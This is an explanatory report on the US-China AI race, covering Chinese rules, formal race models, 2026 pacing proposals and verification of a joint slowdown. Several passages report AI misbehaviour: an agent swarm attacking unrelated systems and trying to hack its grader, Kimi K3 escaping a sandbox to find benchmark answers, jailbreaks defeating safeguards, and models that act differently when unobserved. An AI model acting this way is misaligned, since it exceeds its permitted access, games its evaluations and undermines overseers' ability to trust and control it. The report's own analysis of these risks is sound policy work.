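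Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register if their services could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 for this assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. Many of the prohibited subjects are political, including challenges to the socialist system.

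These rules have caused delays. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American frontier under them, and 346 generative AI services had registered by March 2025. This is good evidence against the claim that binding rules necessarily prevent a country from competing.

Chinese labs' progress under registration rules is limited evidence that strict safety rules would not hinder American companies. The Chinese rules apply to public services and exempt research and internal use, so a lab can train its next model while it waits for approval. China also designed the rules mainly to control content, which may require less technical work than showing that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. And Chinese labs might have advanced faster without the rules.

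Beijing has also limited its own regulation for the sake of competition. The first draft of its generative AI rules, from April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After objections from industry and legal experts, the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and added language in support of innovation. The government later dropped a planned comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda. Chinese regulators seem to share the American worry that heavy rules could slow their companies down, but they have kept binding rules and made them narrower.

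## Does race talk make AI development less safe?

Calling AI development a race could make it more dangerous even if nobody were racing. A government that expects a rival to exploit any delay may drop a safety rule or refuse to share research. An actual race creates a different pressure. Two companies that plan to launch competing products in the same week have a reason to shorten their tests, even if neither calls it a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both the narrative and the race itself, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

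The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More careful language might calm governments, but companies would still compete for customers and investors.

### How belief in a race can start one

Critics often say that race talk can be self-fulfilling. Werner describes a feedback loop in which Western talk of a winner-takes-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's faster progress then seems to justify the talk. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, think this effect matters more than whether the description was originally accurate.

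A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose two governments can each develop AI carefully or race. Each rates the outcome at 4 if both are careful, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it is careful while the other races. If a government thinks the chance that its rival will race is p, its choices are worth:

value of being careful = 4 × (1 − p)

value of racing = 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

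Being careful is better for each government as long as p, its estimate of the chance that the other will race, is below one third. If speeches and newspaper advertisements raise both estimates from 20% to 40%, both governments will race, although neither has changed its aims. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that it was right.

A government's beliefs about its rival matter much less if it would rather race alone than have both sides be careful. If it rates racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever it expects its rival to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say supporters of racing assume the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. They reply that supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

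China's behaviour offers some support for the feedback loop, though China responded more clearly to American policy than to American words. Werner notes that after the chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making semiconductors, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But the fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so China would probably have spent some of the money anyway. The loop is plausible, but it is hard to say who started it, because China's 2017 plan called AI a focus of international competition before most of the American race talk began.

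Race talk could also do less visible harm by making cooperation look like weakness. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that such talk makes sharing information politically sensitive and leads officials to interpret even a precaution as a strategic move. Beijing has its own reasons to want less American talk of a race, but the same problem could affect an American official who wanted to warn China about a dangerous flaw.

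### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of how competition reduces safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

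Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it hates losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability. The leader's lead is the difference between the two capabilities. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below the leader's by more than the lead. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower's options are worth approximately:

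value of undercutting the leader = s − lead

value of letting the leader win = s × (1 − enmity)

These are equal when s × enmity equals the lead, which gives:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would gain by taking fewer than the leader, and the leader would have to cut back to stay ahead. If the leader took fewer than this, it would run a needless risk.

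With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower's expected utility is then 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader on safety or lets the leader win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 80%, although neither team's capability has changed.

Race talk can raise enmity by making defeat sound unbearable. In an essay against safety regulation quoted by Transformer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than an AI disaster has an enmity above 1, outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers the extreme case in which competitors see coming second as an infinite loss. They will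 then rationally remove their safeguards, however bad a catastrophe would be.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their derivation shows that the follower's enmity matters most, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. So while American labs lead, American race talk would do most of its damage by frightening China. A Chinese lab that expected permanent American domination would take greater risks to catch up, which would leave the American leader less room for caution.

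### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or put a lab's lead on this scale. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out several factors, including uncertainty about other teams' safety levels and the gradual way a real race would unfold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster would affect all teams equally. If an accident mainly hurt the company that caused it, a rival would lose less by letting that company win, so the leader could be more careful.

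Some safety work makes AI systems more useful, since customers want software that follows instructions and does not leak their data. It is therefore too simple to assume that safety always slows development. Companies also answer to regulators and courts, and the second-best AI company can still earn a great deal of money. For these reasons, the model overstates the danger of racing to build ordinary commercial products. It fits a race to superintelligence better, because people who expect such a race often think that second place is worth very little and that a disaster would affect everyone.

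Surprisingly, information can make a race more dangerous in the model. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
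| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that does not know where it stands has little reason to take a large risk, because the risk may be unnecessary or may not be enough to win. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. If this is right, publishing the test results that showed how close Kimi K3 had come to the American models gave developers a reason to take larger risks.

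But teams in the model that lack information about their rivals assume those rivals are average, whereas American analysts who lacked information during the missile gap assumed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The model also leaves out a benefit of tests, which can reveal that an AI system is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Their result is a reason to expect trouble when a published gap narrows, but it is a weak argument for hiding the gap.

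### An experiment with a rival

People playing a simplified AI race seem to take more risks when their opponents do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

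The experiment did not confirm the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if an opponent had just made one.

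The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead seemed less likely to choose unsafe development, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Because the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, the patterns need testing with new players.

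Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have behaved more safely without one. It also did not vary the description of the game. A direct test of race talk would give two groups identical rules and tell only one group that it was in a race. The setbacks affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worst AI accidents could harm everyone.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

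*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China. The simplest is that the United States could lose. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American efforts to win could persuade it to start, and the United States would then face a more determined competitor.

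A race could also lead to war. Armed forces that automate more of their decisions leave their leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker country might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. A government might also attack because it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

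Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a country would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might act on an unfounded fear. Xiao worries about a more ordinary mistake, in which one country's AI system malfunctions and the other takes the malfunction for a deliberate attack.

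Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst danger. It stems from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can reward a model for doing what they want without knowing why it complies, so it may behave differently once in use or when it detects that it is not being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

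A race would leave less time to solve this problem. It would also draw money and researchers away from safety work, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to study the problem together. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Schmidt and Wang had themselves promoted the race argument in Washington before giving this warning.

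How much weight each danger deserves depends on whether the builder of a superintelligence could control it. If the builder could, losing the race could be a disaster, and the case for trying to win is stronger. The argument against racing is strongest for those who think loss of control is likely.

### The case for a secure lead

Some people agree that a close race is dangerous and conclude that careful developers should try to get far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a large lead for safety, for example by spending extra time on alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself. A developer with a rival just behind it could not stop to fix a dangerous flaw without losing its lead.

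The formula from "Racing to the Precipice" supports this argument, since at an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. But measures that increase the lead can also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. Export controls could have both effects, because they slow Chinese labs and also show the Chinese government that the US wants to hold China back.

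Aschenbrenner proposes offering to share the benefits with China once an American victory is clear. The offer would reduce enmity, but Chinese leaders would have good reason to fear defeat until it came. An earlier promise might calm them more, if they believed it.

Rendall and colleagues doubt other parts of the plan. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, or refuse to accept American safety rules afterwards. A US government with a monopoly on superintelligence could become a dictatorship at home. The plan also assumes that the US government would use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

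Another problem is that America's lead over China is larger than any one American company's lead over its American rivals. On Artificial Analysis's revised index in October 2026, Anthropic's best model was well ahead of Moonshot's but only one point ahead of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had stopped for a few months to work on safety, OpenAI would probably have passed it well before Moonshot did. The country's lead can provide time for safety work only if the leading American companies all slow down, by agreement or because the government requires it.

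### Pressure from other American companies

The clearest signs that competition weakens safeguards come from rivalry between American companies. In May 2024 OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Washington Post later reported that the company had squeezed its safety testing into one week. China's lag was then at its longest, so fear of a Chinese rival poorly explains the hurry. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers also resigned in 2024, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that they objected to commercial deadlines.

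The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days to examine new models, after sometimes allowing months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but dangerous abilities can take time to find. One tester of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some were found only after two months.

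Chinese competition may have contributed by then. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. This is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese model affected an American company's schedule, but not that OpenAI shortened any safety tests to meet the new dates.

Some companies' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promised to do this publicly and only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense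 to keep such a promise alone while competitors pressed ahead.

A reasonable argument for these provisions is that a company prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous ability if anyone can already get it from another company's model. But if every company has such provisions, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The provisions apply to any developer, so an American competitor could trigger them as easily as a Chinese one.

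Companies also hold a version of the belief that the winner takes everything. Amadori and colleagues quote an early pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This belief raises the stakes between American companies, just as talk of lasting dominance raises them between countries. At the end of 2026 the leading American companies were still closely matched.

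China probably affects AI safety more through US government policy than through companies' launch dates. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers got around Fable's safeguards, and it told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, Fortune (2026) suggested that officials might take harsher measures against China or might loosen such controls to keep American companies ahead. A Chinese advance could thus weaken an American safeguard even if no American lab changed its own tests.

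### Safeguards at Chinese labs

Chinese models have often had weaker protections against misuse. In September 2025, American government testers reported that a version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the cyberattack tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given initial access.

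Some American AI companies also have weak safeguards. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, failed DeepSeek and Zhipu on safety and gave Meta and xAI a D. Its grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a secretive company may look more careless than it is. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for severe risks. Signing is easy, so later test results are better evidence of how strong their safeguards are.

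It is hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from racing. A small company trying to catch up may spend its limited compute on abilities that attract customers and leave safety for later. It may also see little point in building elaborate safeguards for an open-weight model, because users can remove many of them. American chip controls may have encouraged open-weight releases. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Chan said that a shortage of compute makes publishing weights more attractive, since other companies can then run the model for users the developer cannot serve. The controls were meant to help the United States win, but they may have put more powerful models beyond anyone's control.

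Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to preserve general coding skills. This is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights cannot recover the missing knowledge just by removing the refusals, although further training could restore some of it.

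| Model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The K3 and DeepSeek scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removals cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. But without the removals, Moonshot would have released a model that scored higher than DeepSeek's, which anyone could already download.

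This is good evidence that a lab can give up some ability while trying to catch up. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot is willing to put safety first, because most customers want help with ordinary programming and few will miss the ability to attack software. Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for testing, to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the proposal appeared, though it may have known that rules were coming.

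Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like the provisions in the American companies' policies, this standard depends on what competitors do. If another lab publishes a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot could release a more dangerous model of its own and still meet the standard.

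## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow its AI development for some months without losing its lead over China. A slowdown of a year or more would be riskier unless Chinese labs slowed too, either because they depend on American progress or because Beijing agreed to a joint limit. Several leading American AI companies called for some form of pacing in 2026, but by early December neither government had agreed to limit how fast its labs could advance.

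### The proposals of 2026

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, especially ways for companies and countries to check each other's claims, rather than for a slowdown of a particular size.

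Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026). He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking large numbers of computers.

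Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in slowing down, when researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

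Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the overall pace of development. Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, which Amodei said might increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

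In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the 14-day wait is far too short (Häggström, 2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would pass between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, much closer to Amodei's aim. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

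OpenAI made a different proposal, also on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text:

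perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct text a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. The measure is precise, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

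### Tighter limits on China

Amodei wants American labs to slow down and China to have less computing power. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. In November he restated the plan as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

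The two parts are compatible if the aim is to gain time, because controls that slow Chinese labs let American labs slow down for longer before China catches up. Amodei can therefore argue that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Chinese officials and researchers saw Amodei's slowdown plan as an attempt to hold their country back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof" that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the article, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Their criticism appeared in the state-run Global Times,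 but Xiang identified a real difficulty, since China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China will not agree to permanent second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would work only if China could avoid the restrictions by agreeing. Export controls that stay in place whatever Beijing does can delay Chinese labs, but they give Beijing no reason to sign a deal.

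### Objections from Washington and elsewhere

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had warned that regulation would make America lose the race, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. But the plan would also restrict Anthropic, and the company's self-interest is not evidence of whether America would lose its lead by slowing down.

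In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei, whose company he describes as winning the AI race while preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze the current rankings would benefit the leading company. Unlike Sacks, Karpf thinks the main danger comes from a few lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors, so he objects to letting the industry police itself, rather than to regulation.

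Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to international agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which dates from July, before Amodei's essays. They argue that China would cheat while American courts would make American companies comply. They also think a general slowdown would favour China because China is behind in models and hardware. They propose that the United States and its allies instead deny China chips, equipment, software and talent while moving as fast as possible themselves.

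They agree with Amodei about export controls and cite estimates that support his case. The estimates give the main technological chokepoints a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. If so, American labs could slow down for a year or two long before the controls lost most of their effect. But if enforcement stays as poor as Dodge and Hochberg say it is, the advantage will disappear much sooner.

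Their claim about China's motives has not held up as well. If Beijing thought a slowdown would help it catch up, it had an obvious reason to welcome the calls for one in September, but its foreign ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering". This evidence is inconclusive because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with one for tighter chip limits, which Beijing would oppose anyway. Singer thinks China's position could change if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

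American politics is another obstacle. Leicht and Singer wrote in September that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Without government support, companies that agree to slow down together may also face antitrust action, because the law normally bars competitors from coordinating in this way.

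Voters seem more sympathetic to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But someone who wants slower progress may change their mind if China does not slow down too.

### How quickly would a slowdown use up the lead?

Today's capability lag shows how far China is behind, but what matters for pacing is how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. That depends on how much Chinese labs would slow down as a result. A simple way to express it is:

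months of lead lost per month = (1 − v) × (1 − d)

Here v is the American labs' new pace as a fraction of their old one, and d is the share of Chinese progress that follows the American frontier. The lead is measured in months of progress at the old pace, and both countries are assumed to start at that pace.

Suppose American labs have an eight-month lead and halve their pace. If China's speed is unaffected, the lead shrinks by six months a year and is gone in 16 months. If half of China's progress comes from following the American frontier, China slows to three-quarters of its old pace, and the lead shrinks by three months a year and lasts 32 months. The table also includes a three-month lead, which is close to the most recent estimate for open-weight models.

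| Lead at the start | Chinese progress that follows the American frontier | Time until the lead is gone | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | None | 16 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | Half | 32 months | 16 months |
| 3 months | None | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months |

The last column shows how much later American labs reach a given level than they would have at full speed. In 16 months at half pace they make eight months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain eight months. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer but gain the same amount of time in total:

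extra time = lead ÷ (1 − d)

Amodei's extra year or two is therefore hard to get from the lead alone. To gain 12 months, at least a third of Chinese progress would have to follow the American frontier if the lead is eight months, and at least three-quarters if it is three months.

Published estimates of the lag would also be slow to show the change. In the example where China's speed is unaffected, Chinese labs would spend the first eight months reaching levels that American labs had passed at full speed, so the measured lag would stay at eight months. It would then fall to zero over the next eight months. If half of Chinese progress followed the American frontier, the measured lag would at first rise to almost 11 months. An official who relied on these estimates could think the slowdown had not reduced the lead when much of it was already gone.

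The most important assumption is how much of China's progress comes from following America, and nobody has measured it. Distillation and copied techniques suggest that the share is substantial. But an American slowdown might not slow China right away, because Chinese labs could keep learning for months from models that American companies had already released. The lead might therefore shrink faster at first than the table suggests. Later there would be less to copy, and Epoch AI doubts that labs short of compute can compete fully at the frontier, so China might draw level without pulling ahead.

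The effect of a slowdown also depends on the starting pace. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If American labs have all doubled their speed and Chinese labs have not, halving the American pace would return it to its earlier level, and the lead would stop growing but would not shrink. This is the most favourable case for pacing. It becomes less likely as Chinese labs automate more of their research, which they can do with their own models or with American ones.

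The calculation also treats American labs as a single group, so it applies only if the leading companies all slow down together.

### The 2026 summits and the AI dialogue

The two governments had begun to discuss AI before Amodei's first essay. Trump visited Beijing in May, and neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned their technology rivalry, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But in July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the leaders had discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments. These would be the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration.

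Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to put a slowdown on the agenda. It suggested that they define the most urgent safety concerns and share some AI research. These steps would be useful even without a joint limit, and the two governments cannot agree on a limit unless they agree on what it should prevent.

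Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei praised the channel as an "incident reporting hotline". The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

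The state-run Global Times reported in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) that China's official list had eight outcomes. The first was a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The White House used similar words in its title, so the two sides at least agreed on how to describe the relationship.

They did not announce a limit on AI development or a way to verify compliance with one. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also credits the meeting with launching the bilateral AI dialogue but lists technology competition among the unresolved questions.

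An incident channel could still be useful, because a quick explanation might stop one country from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. But the channel would depend on each government being willing to report its own accidents, and it would not slow either country's research.

The best-documented developments since the summit have been competitive rather than cooperative. Seven weeks after the summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as caught between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts a middle course. That course could leave the United States with controls too weak to protect its lead but strict enough to make Beijing less willing to cooperate. There has been a little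 more movement towards oversight within the United States. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for industry-wide measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

### What a joint limit would require

Both sides would first need to agree on what to measure. Leicht and Singer ask whether a "paced" company should be one that stays below certain capability levels or one that limits how much of its computing power it uses to develop new systems. American companies have not agreed on a definition among themselves.

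Each possible limit has a weakness. Chips and electricity are physical, so inspectors could measure them, but a fixed limit on computing power would restrict AI less as methods improved. If efficiency tripled in a year, the same chips would do the work of three times as many. A limit on capability would address the danger more directly, but tests of AI models are imprecise and a lab could hide its best model. An evaluator checking a waiting period like Amodei's would have to see how a company used its newest model internally each day.

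Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking in American companies, where they would have access to models, records and internal messages. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside the staff. The arrangement is much harder between rival countries. Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI, and Beijing would be reluctant to let Americans into DeepSeek, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn valuable secrets. If each country used its own evaluators, the other would have to trust them.

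Dodge and Hochberg think effective verification is almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument. They also say existing controls work badly, citing Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

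Dodge and Hochberg's example is about the use of a finished model, which is very hard to monitor. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. They also want Washington to track these inputs and deny access to them, including chips already sold. Their policy depends on Washington doing this well, and if it can, some of the same methods could help verify a limit.

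Their historical argument is stronger. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other countries knew but lacked the will to respond. An agreement on AI would therefore need both a way to detect cheating and a planned response to it, such as ending the slowdown or imposing new trade restrictions.

Verification does not have to be perfect if the leader has a large enough lead. Suppose both countries halve their pace, but China secretly returns to full speed. It would gain half a month of progress on the United States for every month it went undetected. If inspectors had a 20% chance of catching it each month, they would take five months on average, and China would have gained two and a half months by then. It would have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of going undetected for a whole year and gaining six months. The United States would still be ahead after that year if it had started with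 an eight-month lead, but not if it had started with a three-month lead.

Automated research would leave inspectors much less time. If the secret project ran at four times the old pace, it would gain three and a half months every month and erase an eight-month lead in a little over two. It might also need fewer people, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. The pacing proposals are mainly meant to prevent rapid self-improvement, but that is also when a joint limit would be hardest to trust.

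China would also need assurance that American labs were complying with a slowdown. It has no lead to protect it if they cheat, and American companies already keep powerful models private for weeks or months. China would therefore have good reason to demand more access to American labs than the United States would want to give.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and perhaps help countries make binding commitments. An AI inspector might, for example, search a lab's records and report only whether the lab had broken the rules, which would protect trade secrets. But each country would first have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and the employees who signed the July letter wanted governments to start developing verification tools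 before they needed them.

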